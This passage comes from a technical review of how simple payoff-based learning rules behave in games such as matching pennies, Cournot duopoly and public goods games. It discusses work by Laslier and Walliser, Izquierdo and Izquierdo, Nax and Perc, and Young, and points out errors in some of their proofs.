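The rule does lead to equilibrium in some games. When both players receive the same payoff from every outcome, they converge to a Nash equilibrium in definite actions, though if there are two, they may reach the worse one, depending on where they start. They also reach equilibrium in any zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, that has an equilibrium in definite actions. Matching pennies is a zero-sum game without one.

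### Widening cycles in matching pennies

In matching pennies, A wants the coins to match and B wants them to differ. Suppose A shows heads slightly more often than the equilibrium half of the time, and B has begun to show tails more often. B gains from this every round and continues. A loses whatever B gains, so A reverses direction every round, raising the frequency of heads by one step and then lowering it by one. Laslier and Walliser call this movement "crab-wise" because the pair travels sideways, with only B's frequency changing overall.

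B keeps moving towards tails until its bias towards tails is larger than A's bias towards heads. A then gains by showing more tails, and the players exchange roles. A moves steadily towards tails while B loses every round and shuffles. Once A passes the halfway mark, B starts to gain by moving back towards heads, and A follows later. The two probabilities trace a square around the equilibrium.

The square grows because each turn comes slightly late. Suppose the players move in steps of one percentage point, and A begins by shuffling between 53% and 54% heads while B falls. When the roles change, B shuffles between 45% and 46%, then A between 44% and 45%, then B between 56% and 57%. The shuffling player's average distance from the equilibrium grows from 3.5 points to 4.5, 5.5 and then 6.5. Laslier and Walliser prove that every turn takes the path further out. In the long run the square fills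 the whole range, and each player goes back and forth between showing almost only heads and almost only tails. Each still shows heads about half the time overall, as in the earlier example of cycling.

Economists had known for decades that mixed equilibria are hard to learn. In *Learning the Optimal Strategy in a Zero-Sum Game*, Crawford (1974) considered players who do not know the payoffs but can record what happens. He showed that for almost all zero-sum games with a mixed solution, a wide class of plausible learning rules is locally unstable, meaning that play starting near the solution does not settle there. According to Hopkins (1995) in *Learning, Matching and Aggregation*, Crawford (1985) showed in *Learning behavior and mixed-strategy Nash equilibria* that all mixed equilibria are unstable under rules of this kind.

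Crawford's players differ from those of Laslier and Walliser. *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Krishna and Sjöström, 1995) describes Crawford's players as having a limited memory. They compare how an action would have done against the opponent's recent play with how their own mixture did, then shift probability towards the actions that did better. This is closer to gradient learning than to win-continue, lose-reverse, because it separates the effect of a player's own choice from the effect of the opponent's.

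Gradient learning in matching pennies shows how such rules can fail. Let X and Y be the distances of A's and B's probabilities of heads from one half. A's own slope is 4Y and B's is −4X. Each player's incentive thus depends entirely on the other's probability, and A has no reason to return to one half as long as B is there. If each moves by h times the slope, then after one round

new X² + new Y² = (1 + 16h²) × (X² + Y²)

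The players always move in a straight line at right angles to the direction of the equilibrium, so each step takes them farther from it. With h = 0.05, the squared distance grows by 4% a round. As in stubborn learning, this happens because the players circle the equilibrium in steps of finite size, but here the circles widen faster the farther out the players are.

Learning rules that use more memory than the two rounds in win-continue, lose-reverse can help players approach equilibrium. In fictitious play, where players respond to all of the opponent's past actions, the frequencies of the actions converge to equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game. Krishna and Sjöström point out that in matching pennies the players may still cycle through heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-tails and tails-heads in a fixed order, so only the frequencies converge. In *The Lagging Anchor Algorithm*, Dahl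 modified gradient learning so that each player is also drawn towards a weighted average of their own earlier strategies. This damps the oscillation, and Dahl proved that play converges for some zero-sum games.

Crawford's result also concerns individuals. Hopkins studied large populations whose members meet at random and learn by fictitious play or a gradient rule. He found that the population's average behaviour can converge to a mixed equilibrium even though no individual's does. He showed this for equilibria that meet a stability condition from evolutionary biology, in games where both players come from the same population. His result does not cover matching pennies, where the players have distinct roles, or two people who play only each other, since they have no population to average over.

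### Shocks to costs and prices

A serious objection to the collusion result is that Huck and colleagues let firms sometimes move in the wrong direction but kept the relationship between output and profit fixed. Izquierdo and Izquierdo (2015), in *The “Win-Continue, Lose-Reverse” Rule in Cournot Oligopolies*, let costs and prices fluctuate a little and found that the firms typically drift back towards the Nash equilibrium.

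In Izquierdo and Izquierdo's main example, the price is 100 minus total output, and two firms change their output in steps of 0.1. Under collusion, each firm would make 21.43 units and the price would be 57.14. At the Nash equilibrium, each would make 28.13 units and the price would be 43.75. Izquierdo and Izquierdo compared three kinds of disturbance, running 100 simulations at each level of disturbance and recording the average price over 100,000 rounds.

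- When firms occasionally chose a direction at random, they went on colluding, even if they did so fairly often.
- When each firm's costs varied randomly and separately from its rival's, collusion broke down and output moved towards the Nash equilibrium.
- When the price each firm received varied separately, the effect was stronger still, and variation of 1% was enough to eliminate collusion completely.

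A price variation of 1% is large compared with the change in profit that the firms are trying to detect. If both firms cut output by one step from the Nash equilibrium, each gains about 2.8 in profit. Each firm's revenue there is about 1,230, so a 1% variation in price can add or subtract about 12. A firm therefore often sees its profit fall after a joint cut that would otherwise have raised it, and reverses direction. Its rival, whose price varied differently, may keep cutting. Soon the two firms' moves have little to do with each other, and each firm ends up following the slope of its profit with respect to its own output, which leads to the Nash equilibrium.

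Errors in direction disrupt collusion much less than fluctuating prices do, because the firms still get accurate information about profit. If one firm goes the wrong way near the collusive outcome, the two move in opposite directions for a round. As in the table above, the one that expanded gains and the other loses, so both expand in the next round. This takes them towards the Nash equilibrium, but because they are now moving in the same direction, both see their profits fall and both reverse. Izquierdo and Izquierdo find that the firms start to return to the collusive outcome after two rounds. When prices fluctuate, the firms may misread the result of any move, including the joint moves that would have brought them back.

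On this account, shocks undermine collusion when they affect the firms differently. Izquierdo and Izquierdo tested this by giving both firms' prices a common random component as well as a separate one. Collusion suffered less when the common component was larger. Seasonal changes in demand raise or lower everyone's price together, so although they may mislead both firms, the firms still move in the same direction. Differences in quality, delivery times, middlemen or local conditions affect the firms unequally and lead them to move in different directions.

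Cost shocks mattered less than price shocks in these simulations, mainly because the firms' revenue was several times their costs, so a given percentage change in costs affected profit less than the same percentage change in price. When Izquierdo and Izquierdo added a fixed cost of 900, which brought costs close to revenue, the two kinds of shock had similar effects. They also found that separate price shocks undo collusion among more than two firms, and that as the number of firms grows, prices approach those of perfect competition.

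How much this weakens directional learning as an explanation depends on the setting. It is a strong objection to using directional learning to explain high prices in real markets, where firms' costs and prices rarely move exactly together. Izquierdo and Izquierdo therefore doubt that a firm accused of price fixing could plausibly plead that it had only followed an innocent rule of thumb. The objection is weaker for a laboratory game with a fixed payoff formula, where disturbances come only from the players' actions.

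Step size also matters. Steps of 0.1 are less than half a per cent of output, so the firms have to detect very small effects. If they moved by 2 units at a time, a joint cut from the Nash equilibrium would raise each firm's profit by about 48, four times the effect of the largest price shock of 1%. Firms that take larger steps should therefore be able to stay below Nash output in some conditions where firms that take smaller steps cannot. Near the collusive outcome, however, joint moves change profit little, so shocks would still obscure their effects.

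Players can also disturb each other without any shocks to payoffs. Izquierdo and Izquierdo cite earlier simulations in which each firm's step size varied from round to round, and this too could push firms towards the Nash equilibrium. Unequal steps that stayed constant did not have this effect in the simulations of Huck and colleagues. The difference matters because people rarely move by the same amount every time. Huck and colleagues do not expect full collusion if even some players occasionally break the rule, and they offer this as one reason why participants in a market experiment did not collude.

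### A rival who does not follow the rule

A companion article, *The “Win-Continue, Lose-Reverse” Rule in Oligopolies*, simulates the rule against other strategies and reports that it is easy to exploit. For example, in the market where price is 12 minus total output, if B fixes its output at 6, A follows the rule to its best reply of 3 and stays near it. B earns 18, the same as under collusion, but A earns only 9.

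B can do better than that by moving in larger steps. In the simulations with unequal steps, a firm whose steps were k times as large ended up with k times its rival's output, while total output remained at the collusive level of 6 units. With k = 2, B earns 24 instead of 18. With k = 5, B makes 5 units and earns 30, leaving A with 1 unit and a profit of 6, well below its Nash equilibrium profit of 16. A cannot detect this because it sees only its own output and profit, and its profit does rise each time the two firms cut back together from too high an output.

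Collusion between two directional learners is therefore not stable in the sense that Nash equilibrium is, because either could gain by adopting a different rule. A player who understood the market and watched the other for a while would have good reason to switch. The result applies best where neither player understands the market, or where neither suspects that anyone else is involved.

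## Many players: contributions to a public good

Two players who use win-continue, lose-reverse leave the Nash equilibrium because their moves become synchronized. In a larger group, each player's payoff depends on many people who may be moving in different directions. Nax and Perc modelled this case with a public goods game and attribute the group's lasting departure from equilibrium to players who happen to start contributing in the same round. But much of the movement in the model is random, and learning seems to lower contributions on average.

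### The model

Each of n players has one unit of money and either keeps it or contributes it. A player earns 1 for keeping it, plus R for every unit that anyone contributes. Players do not know R, how many others there are, or whether R stays the same from round to round, so their learning is completely uncoupled.

Each player has a probability p of contributing in each round. The player then compares the last two rounds and raises p by a step δ, lowers it by δ, or leaves it unchanged.

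| Choice compared with the last round | Payoff rose | Payoff fell | Payoff unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to contributing | p goes up | p goes down | Neutral rule |
| Switched to keeping | p goes down | p goes up | Neutral rule |
| Same choice | Neutral rule | Neutral rule | Neutral rule |

Under the neutral rule, p rises by δ, falls by δ or stays the same, each with probability one third, except that a player at p = 0 or p = 1 stays there. To keep the group from getting stuck, Nax and Perc add perturbations: with a small probability ε, a player ignores the table and moves p up, down or not at all, with equal probability, even from 0 or 1. At ε = 0.1, the value in their main simulations, a perturbation moves a player at 0 upwards about once in 30 rounds.

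When a player makes the same choice twice in a row, the neutral rule applies and p moves at random, whatever happened to the payoff. This happens half of the time for a player with p = 0.5 and 82% of the time for a player with p = 0.1.

Contributing can reinforce itself, as in a group with R = 0.7 where everyone has been keeping their money and earning 1. Two players, Ben and Carla, each contribute with probability p = 0.1, and the rest have p = 0. If Ben and Carla happen to contribute in the same round, each earns 2 × 0.7 = 1.4, so both move up to p = 0.2. In the next round they will most likely both go back to keeping their money (probability 64%). If they do, their payoffs drop to 1, and because the drop followed a switch away from contributing, both move up again, to p = 0.3.

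If Ben had contributed alone, he would have earned 0.7 and moved down to 0. If both had contributed but only Carla had stopped in the next round, she would have earned 1.7 and moved back down. The gain thus depends on both starting together and making the same choices afterwards. Nax and Perc compare what may follow to a stampede. Once some players have learned to contribute more often, further simultaneous contributions become more likely, which may draw in others.

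### How many have to move together

When m players start contributing at the same time and nobody else changes, each gives up 1 and receives mR, so they all gain if mR is more than 1. This takes at least two players at R = 0.7 and at least four at R = 0.3.

Nax and Perc use this number to measure how stable an equilibrium is. An outcome is a k-strong equilibrium if no group of k or fewer players can all gain by changing their choices together. When k = 1, this is the ordinary Nash equilibrium. When k = n, it is the strong equilibrium proposed by the game theorist Robert Aumann in 1959, in which no group of any size can all gain this way. For the outcome in which everyone keeps their money, the greatest k is the largest whole number for which kR is at most 1.

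In an example with 16 players, Nax and Perc plot the line k = 17 − r, where r is the multiplier, equal to 16 times R. They describe the line as a bound on k, but the bound is very loose.

| R | Greatest k | Contributors needed for all to gain | Value of 17 − r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 11 | 15.4 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 5 | 13 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 3 | 10.6 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 2 | 5.8 |

At R = 0.7, the zero-contribution equilibrium withstands changes by at most one player. Reading k off the line makes it seem much harder to upset than it is.

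The printed definition also needs a correction. It requires that no joint move by k or fewer players benefit any member of the group, but it should require only that no such move benefit every member. As printed, it would rule out zero contributions at k = 2 for every value of R, because one member of a pair could contribute while the other contributed nothing and gained R. Yet Nax and Perc call zero contributions n-strong when R is below 1/n, which makes sense only if a joint move has to benefit every member to count against them.

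Others had defined the idea the same way. Andelman, Feldman and Mansour (2009), in *Strong price of anarchy*, use the term k-strong equilibrium, and theirs fails only when every member of the coalition does better. *Stability Scores* (2011) uses the same test and adds a stricter standard, under which an equilibrium also fails if some members gain and none lose. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (2026) draws the same distinction for a related family of equilibria. In the public goods game, both standards give the same k. If m contributors only just break even, another member who contributes nothing would gain without hurting them, but m + 1 contributors would all gain too, so the smallest group that can upset the equilibrium is the same size under either standard.

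The underlying number goes back further, to Schelling's (1973) *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, which extended the prisoner's dilemma to many people. Schelling identified the size of the smallest coalition that gains when its members each make the individually worse choice. He too called it k, though his k is one more than the k above. He also said that the situation determines whether the coalition's size, its share of the population, or the number of people outside it matters. Whalers who limit their catch may gain nothing if enough others hunt freely. In a public goods game with a given R, people who keep their money don't harm contributors, so two contributors at R = 0.7 gain as much in a group of 1,600 as in a group of 16.

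Schelling had in mind people who understood what they were doing and might sign an agreement. The players in the model lack that understanding and can reach the right number only by accident.

### The proposition and the simulations

According to a proposition by Nax and Perc, the long-run average of p is below one half if R is below 1. In that case, the average rises with the frequency of perturbations and the size of steps, and falls as k increases. If R is 1 or more, contributing is a best reply and the average is above one half, but more frequent perturbations and larger steps lower it. As a corollary, when perturbations become vanishingly rare, contributions go to zero for R below 1 and to the maximum for R of 1 or more.

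In the simulations with ε = 0.1, groups with very small steps end up close to the Nash equilibrium at every value of R. With larger steps, many players contribute below R = 1, and more do as R and δ increase, while above R = 1 some players start to keep their money, even though doing so is a mistake. Neither mixing players at random between groups nor changing the population size makes a qualitative difference, though smaller populations settle sooner.

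The rise in contributions with R matters most for the puzzle in the laboratory data. One explanation is that players lose less from a mistake when R is high. That can't apply here, because the players don't know how much they lose from a mistake, so Nax and Perc offer the group mechanism as a complement to it.

### What players learn when they switch

How often does switching lead a player towards contributing? Call D the number of other players who have just switched to contributing minus the number who have just switched to keeping. A player who switches to contributing sees a change in payoff of

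R × (D + 1) − 1

which is positive only if D is greater than 1/R − 1. This is the threshold from Ann's case, now for a choice of all or nothing. In the same way, a player who switches to keeping sees the payoff fall, and so moves back up, only if D is below −(1/R − 1).

Suppose that a net rise among the other players is as likely as an equally large net fall, and that their switches are independent of the player's own. For any R below 1, the threshold is above zero, so D exceeds it less than half the time. Under these assumptions, players learn to keep their money more often than they learn to contribute it, whatever the value of k.

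The tendency can be weak, however. Suppose 15 others each contribute with probability 0.5. At R = 0.7 the threshold is 0.43, and a net switch by one other player, which has a probability of 43%, is enough to make a player's own switch a mistake. A player who switches therefore moves towards the better reply 57% of the time, only a little more often than chance. At R = 0.3 it takes a net switch by three others, so the player moves towards the better reply 82% of the time.

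Group size also matters. The table gives the percentage of switches after which a player moves towards keeping, when everyone else has p = 0.5.

| Group size | R = 0.3 | R = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98% | 66% |
| 16 | 82% | 57% |
| 40 | 71% | 55% |
| 100 | 64% | 53% |

In a large group, the others' switches add up to bigger swings in a player's payoff, which obscure the effect of the player's own unit. The difference in contributions between the two values of R shrinks from 33 percentage points in groups of 4 to 11 in groups of 100. This resembles the laboratory results of Isaac and colleagues, in which the effect of R disappeared in large groups and returned only when they cut R to 0.03. In the model, with that R and a group of 40, switching to contributing would raise a player's payoff only if at least 33 of the 39 others also switched.

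The resemblance is encouraging, but it does not support directional learning alone. Isaac and colleagues had worked out the same threshold for a theory in which people look ahead and contribute in the hope that others will follow. They divided it by the number of other players to find how much each would have to give on average for every token a person contributes. In groups of 4 this comes to 0.11 tokens at R = 0.75 and 0.78 at R = 0.30. In groups of 100 both figures are close to zero. With 40 players and R = 0.03 the figure rises again to 0.83. Their theory therefore makes much the same prediction about group size as directional learning, which assumes that people know nothing.

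More awkwardly, the model's behavior changes with R only in jumps, because players consider whether their payoff rose or fell but not by how much, and D is always a whole number. For every R between 0.5 and 1, a net switch by one other player is both necessary and sufficient, so the process is identical at R = 0.51 and R = 0.99. The model therefore cannot produce the gradual rise that van den Berg and colleagues measured between R = 0.55 and R = 0.7, unless players can contribute part of their money, which would make the jumps smaller.

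With 16 players and R = 0.7, the group as a whole moves towards contributing whenever total contributions change by two or more, even if they fall. After such a rise, the players who joined move up and those who left move down, and there are more joiners than leavers. After such a fall, both groups are worse off, so the leavers move back up and the joiners move down, and now there are more leavers. Only rounds in which the total changes by no more than one discourage contributions.

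With everyone at p = 0.5, about 40% of rounds are quiet. In a typical quiet round, nearly eight players switch, and all of them step down. In the other 60% of rounds, steps up outnumber steps down by only about three on average. Across all rounds, steps down therefore outnumber steps up by an average of a little over one per round for the whole group.

### Moving together by chance

For learning to push the group away from equilibrium on average, players would have to switch in the same direction more often than they would by choosing independently. In the earlier two-player models this happens by itself. Laslier and Walliser's players move in the same direction because they compare average payoffs and change their probabilities every round. Nax and Perc's players instead react to the outcomes of single random choices. With two players, both at p = 0.5 and R = 0.7, a player who switches learns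 to keep rather than contribute 75% of the time, because the other switches in the same direction in only a quarter of rounds. This game is also a prisoner's dilemma and the learning rule is almost the same as Laslier and Walliser's, but the random choices prevent the coordination that produced cooperation in their model.

Some coordination remains because many players may raise p in the same round, which makes a net switch to contributing more likely. The size of this effect depends on δ. If all 16 players went from 0.5 to 0.6 at once, D would average 1.5, but players would still learn to contribute after only about 48% of switches in either direction. If they all went from 0.5 to 0.7, the figure would be about 61%, and the group would push p up further for a round.

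A stampede is therefore possible when steps are large and nearly everyone moves at once. Nax and Perc give a much weaker condition in their discussion, that a critical number of people make the wrong choice together once. Ben and Carla met Nax and Perc's condition. They ended up at p = 0.3, where each is more likely to contribute alone than together with the other, and whoever contributes alone moves down.

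### Counting perturbations

The proof of the proposition uses a standard method, which finds where a group will spend its time by counting the perturbations needed to move it from one resting place to another. This works because, when perturbations are rare, a change that needs two of them is far less likely than a change that needs only one. If each has a one in a thousand chance, two coincide about once in a million.

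For R below 1, Nax and Perc argue that a player at p = 1 needs one perturbation to start moving down to 0, whereas a player at 0 needs at least k perturbations to start moving up, because k players have to contribute together before all of them gain. The move up would then have a probability of order ε to the power k. As ε shrinks, this probability becomes negligible relative to that of the move down, and contributions disappear.

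The count is off by one. By the definition of k, a group of size k does not gain, and a group needs k + 1 players to do so. This matters at R = 0.7, where k is 1, because the printed count gives one perturbation in each direction and so does not show where the group ends up.

Replacing k by k + 1 would fix this, but the more basic problem is that a player's p can rise from 0 to 1 without any help from others. Suppose a single perturbation raises one player's p from 0 to 0.1 while everyone else stays at 0. Each time this player starts contributing, the payoff falls and p goes down a step. Each time the player stops, the payoff recovers and p goes down another step. But whenever the player repeats the previous choice, the neutral rule moves p at random, and a long enough run of upward moves takes p to 1, where it stays.

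Such runs are rare if steps are small. Under the rules as printed, about 1 in 17,000 of these first nudges ends with the player at 1 when δ = 0.1, and about 1 in 260 when δ = 0.2, where the climb takes half as many steps. As long as R is below 1, neither figure depends on R, and so neither depends on k.

Contributions fall far more easily than they rise. When δ = 0.1 and a perturbation moves a lone contributor from 1 to 0.9, the player continues down to 0 about 46% of the time. Both movements begin with one perturbation, so making perturbations rarer slows them equally and leaves the balance between them unchanged. As ε approaches zero, the average contribution approaches 0.013% for δ = 0.1 and 0.66% for δ = 0.2.

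The corollary is therefore false as stated, though the error does not matter in practice when steps are small. The loss of k is more serious. When perturbations are very rare, players nearly always make these journeys one at a time, while the others stay at 0 or 1. So groups that gain together never form, and the strength of the equilibrium does not affect the result.

The count for R of 1 or more has a similar flaw. Nax and Perc write that a contributor who switches to keeping sees a gain only if at least two others start contributing, but one is enough. The player gains 1 by keeping the unit, loses the R it would have returned, and gets R back from the new contributor's unit, for a net gain of 1.

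### A conflict with the simulations

The corollary also conflicts with the simulations in the same article. At R = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, starting from zero contributions, Nax and Perc find that the group leaves equilibrium for every positive ε they tried. Rarer perturbations delay the departure but lower the eventual level of contributions only slightly, even when ε is extremely small. The group stays at equilibrium only when ε is exactly zero. If contributions vanished as ε approached zero, they should have declined steadily, with no jump at ε = 0.

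The single-player calculation makes this harder to understand, because it gives almost no contributions at δ = 0.1 once perturbations are rare enough. The simulated values of ε may have been too large for the number of players, so that several were usually adjusting p at once. Another possible explanation is that the model's description gives two ranges for p. The rules let players reach 0 and 1 and stay there, but an earlier line restricts p to values between δ and 1 − δ.

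The narrower range would explain the simulations rather well. A group placed at zero would stay there if ε were zero. Once a perturbation moved a player away from zero, that player could never return, and the neutral rule would keep p moving. The frequency of perturbations would then affect how soon the group left equilibrium but hardly affect where it settled, as in the simulations. But the range itself would then produce part of the result. With δ = 0.3, for instance, nobody could contribute less than 30% of the time or more than 70%, whatever they learned. Contributions below R = 1 and free-riding above it would both grow with δ even if players learned perfectly.

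### Learning and random drift

Nax and Perc acknowledge that chance plays a part. They write that after the first players raise their contributions above zero, the neutral rule takes over and "the random drift sooner or later gains momentum". It is unclear how much of the lasting departure from equilibrium is due to learning rather than to this drift.

Players who ignored payoffs and always moved p at random would, by symmetry, contribute half of the time on average. The proposition implies that directional learners contribute less than this in the long run whenever R is less than 1. Learning therefore moves them towards equilibrium but not all the way there, and the remaining contributions come from the random movement of p.

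Whether the downward tendency or the random movement dominates depends on the step size, δ. In the same group of 16, with everyone near p = 0.5 and R = 0.7, half of a player's moves are neutral and the other half go down 57% of the time, so p falls by an average of 0.07 steps per round. The random part of the movement is about 0.9 steps per round. Random movements partly cancel out while the downward tendency accumulates, but it takes about 160 rounds for the two to become equal, and by then random movement has typically carried a player 11 or 12 steps. With δ = 0.1, only 10 steps separate never contributing from always contributing, so players can cross the whole range before the downward tendency becomes noticeable. With δ = 0.01, the same random movement covers only about a tenth of the range, so the downward tendency dominates.

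At R = 0.3 the downward tendency is more than four times as strong. The total downward movement matches a player's random wandering after about 8 rounds, when the player has wandered fewer than three steps.

This explains the main pattern in the simulations, in which small steps lead to equilibrium and large steps and a high R lead away from it. The explanation does not require groups that gain together. It is only a rough guide, because the tendency changes as players move. Near equilibrium, when the 15 others contribute with probability 0.1, they switch less often, and a player at R = 0.7 who switches moves in the right direction 62% of the time instead of 57%. But a player who also has p = 0.1 switches in only 18% of rounds, and the other 82% of that player's moves are random.

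*Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts, 2008) shows in a related model that average tendencies can also mislead about the long run. Two players in a prisoner's dilemma repeat whatever earns them more than a fixed target and avoid whatever earns them less. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and a target of 2, the average tendency leads both players toward cooperating 37% of the time. Yet mutual cooperation pays 3, which is above the target, so once both players are certain to cooperate, they never stop. Fast learners reach their long-run behaviour quickly, while slow learners go through two distinct phases first, and a small rate of mistakes can change the outcome dramatically. In that model, as in the public goods game, the explanation depends partly on the speed of learning, which has to be established from evidence about people.

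The best evidence that chance causes most of the deviation from equilibrium comes from R above 1, where the equilibrium is for everyone to contribute. If m players stop contributing together, each gains 1 but loses mR, which is more, so they all see their payoffs fall and go back to contributing. Since no group is rewarded for stopping together, the equilibrium is as strong as an equilibrium can be, yet in the simulations it still erodes when steps are large. Nax and Perc attribute the erosion of the free-riding equilibrium below R = 1 to its low k-strength, but that explanation cannot apply here. The players who keep their money must have stopped contributing through the neutral rule, through perturbations, or by stopping just as someone else started and wrongly attributing their higher payoff to having stopped.

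Misreadings of that last kind also occur below R = 1, and they are more common when R is high, so R affects contributions. This account is close to the confusion explanation of the laboratory results. It requires no chance coalition, and it predicts that people who begin by contributing about half of their money will gradually contribute less, with a faster decline when R is low. Experiments show roughly this pattern, although a directional rule fitted the contributions in *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior* less well than four other models. The account also predicts a long-run average below one half for any R under 1. In the experiment by van den Berg and colleagues, people with the highest R were still contributing more than half of their money in the tenth round. Ten rounds are too few to show where they would have settled, but they had also contributed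 more than half from the start.

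## Own-payoff rules that do reach Nash equilibrium

Players who use win-continue, lose-reverse know nothing about the game, but their ignorance alone doesn't explain where they end up. Other rules use just as little information and take players to Nash equilibrium in the same games. Young (2008), in *Learning by Trial and Error*, describes one that works in almost every game with a pure equilibrium, meaning an equilibrium in which players choose definite actions instead of mixing.

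### Young's rule step by step

Each player remembers one action and the payoff they expect from it. Young calls these the player's benchmarks. The player is also in one of four moods.

- **Content.** The player repeats the benchmark action, but with a small probability ε tries another one at random. If the experiment pays more than the benchmark, the new action and payoff become the benchmarks. Otherwise the player goes back to the old action.
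- **Hopeful.** A content player becomes hopeful when the payoff rises without an experiment, which means that somebody else has changed. The player repeats the action for another round. If the payoff is still higher, the player becomes content again and expects the higher payoff from then on.
- **Watchful.** A content player becomes watchful when the payoff falls without an experiment, and also waits a round. If the payoff is still lower, the player becomes discontent.
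- **Discontent.** The player picks an action at random every round. Each time, there is some chance that the player settles for that action and its payoff and becomes content.

A hopeful or watchful player whose payoff returns to the benchmark simply becomes content again.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, suppose A and B both cooperate and are content with 3 each. Eventually one of them, say A, tries defecting, earns 4 and keeps defecting. B earns 0 for two rounds in a row, becomes discontent and starts choosing at random. If B then defects twice in a row, A's payoff drops from 4 to 1 and A becomes discontent too. Both then search until they settle again. They may return to mutual cooperation, but another single experiment will upset it.

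Mutual defection is much harder to upset. If A tries cooperating, A earns 0 and goes back to defecting. B earns 4 for one round, becomes hopeful, and is content with 1 again when A defects. The players leave mutual defection only after two experiments close together. If both try cooperating in the same round, each earns 3 and adopts cooperation. If A experiments twice in a row, B comes to expect 4, is disappointed when A stops, and starts searching.

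With ε = 0.01, both players experiment in the same round about once every 10,000 rounds. The cooperation that follows lasts about 50 rounds on average before one of them tries defecting.

### What Young proves

In general, one experiment is enough to move players away from an outcome that is not an equilibrium, because some player can gain by changing alone. Moving them away from a pure equilibrium takes at least two experiments. One experiment has a probability of order ε and two have a probability of order ε², so when ε is small the players stay at equilibrium far longer than anywhere else.

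Young's theorem covers games with finitely many players and actions and at least one pure equilibrium. The games must also be interdependent, meaning that for any combination of actions, any group that excludes at least one player can change some outsider's payoff by changing its own actions. In such games, the share of rounds that players spend at a pure equilibrium can be made arbitrarily close to 100% by making ε small enough. For two-player games, the theorem holds without interdependence.

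The public goods game meets these conditions, because any change in a group's contributions changes everyone else's payoff. Therefore, when R is between 1/n and 1, players who use Young's rule contribute nothing almost all the time. The two-player version of the theorem covers the Cournot duopoly if the firms choose from a finite list of outputs. In the example where price is 12 minus total output and firms choose outputs in half units, the pure equilibria are 4 units each, or 4.5 for one firm and 3.5 for the other. Total output is 8 in every equilibrium, compared with 6 under collusion.

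Interdependence matters because a player whose payoff the others cannot lower may never start searching. In Young's counterexample, a third player earns the same whatever anyone does. If this player starts out content with an action that leaves the other two without an equilibrium between them, the three never reach an equilibrium, even though the full game has one.

Players keep experimenting, so they sometimes leave equilibrium and have to find it again. The theorem therefore does not imply that play converges. It also does not specify how long the search takes, which could be a serious problem with many players. Young does not offer the rule as a description of how people behave.

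### Mixed equilibria and better equilibria

Matching pennies has no pure equilibrium, so Young's theorem does not apply to it, but an earlier rule called regret testing does. *Regret testing* (Foster and Young, 2006) introduced the rule, in which a player keeps the same mixed strategy for a "day" of many rounds. The paper describes the strategy as a hat full of tickets with actions written on them.

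1. Each round, the player draws a ticket, takes that action and puts the ticket back.
2. Occasionally a phone call distracts the player, who then picks an action with equal probabilities instead of drawing a ticket.
3. At the end of the day, the player compares the average payoff from the hat with the average payoff from each action taken during phone calls.
4. If one of those actions did better than the hat by more than a fixed tolerance, the player picks a new hat at random. Otherwise the player keeps the old one.

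Suppose A's hat gives heads 70% of the time and B's gives heads half the time. A averages zero from either side of the coin, so A keeps the hat. B wins when the coins differ, and averages 0.4 a round by showing tails during phone calls but zero by using the hat. B therefore picks a new hat, and unless the new hat is close to even, A now has a reason to change too. They keep their hats for long only when both hats are nearly even.

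Foster and Young prove that in every finite two-player game, players who follow this rule are very likely to be close to equilibrium on any sufficiently late day, provided the days are long enough, the hats fine enough, the calls rare enough and the tolerance small enough. This is stronger than the result for fictitious play in matching pennies, where only the average frequencies approach equilibrium. Germano and Lugosi modified the rule so that players' mixed strategies converge to equilibrium with probability one in finite games with any number of players.

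Neither rule favours equilibria with higher payoffs. Pradelski and Young (2010), in *Learning Efficient Nash Equilibria in Distributed Systems*, changed Young's rule so that discontent players are more likely to settle when their payoff is high, and content players are more likely to adopt an improvement when it is large. In interdependent games with a pure equilibrium, players then spend nearly all their time at the pure equilibrium with the highest total payoff, if experiments are rare enough.

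The requirement that experiments be rare enough can be very demanding. In one of Pradelski and Young's examples, two players earn 40 each if both choose the first action and 50 each if both choose the second. Leaving either equilibrium takes two experiments, so which one is favored depends on where players settle when both are searching. They settle on the better equilibrium with probability proportional to ε^0.10 and on the worse one with probability proportional to ε^0.12. At ε = 0.01 the better one is only 1.1 times as likely, and ε would have to be 10⁻⁵⁰ for it to be ten times as likely.

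If a game has no pure equilibrium, this version of the rule can itself produce a persistent deviation from Nash equilibrium. Pradelski and Young show that players then spend most of their time at particular outcomes where the total payoff is high and no player would gain much by switching actions.

### Limits on such rules

A rule is uncoupled if it does not depend on other players' payoffs, though it may depend on their actions. Completely uncoupled rules are a special case. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) proved in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* that no uncoupled rule guarantees convergence to Nash equilibrium in all games if players adjust smoothly and without randomness.

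One of Hart and Mas-Colell's examples is a game by James Jordan in which three players sit in a circle and each wants to choose a different action from the next player. In the only equilibrium, all three mix evenly between two actions. Suppose player 1 starts choosing one action 55% of the time while the others stay at 50%. If player 3's payoffs were slightly different, 55% would be player 1's equilibrium strategy, and a rule that always finds equilibrium would have to let player 1 stay there. Player 1's rule cannot depend on player 3's payoffs, so player 1 must also stay at 55% in the original game. The same argument applies to the other players, so no player corrects their own deviation while the other two are at 50%. Hart and Mas-Colell show that the players' reactions to each other cannot make up for this.

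Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) went further in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, where they showed that for some games, any rule that computes the players' next mixed strategies from their current ones has starting points from which play never reaches equilibrium.

Randomness lets players search until they hit on an equilibrium by luck, but no player can recognize one alone. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, solved this for players who see each other's actions and know their own payoffs. If no one changed their action between the last two rounds and a player's action is a best reply, the player repeats it. Otherwise the player picks at random. Play then reaches a pure equilibrium and stays there in every game that has one. With only one round of memory, no uncoupled rule (one that doesn't depend on other players' payoffs) can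 guarantee this.

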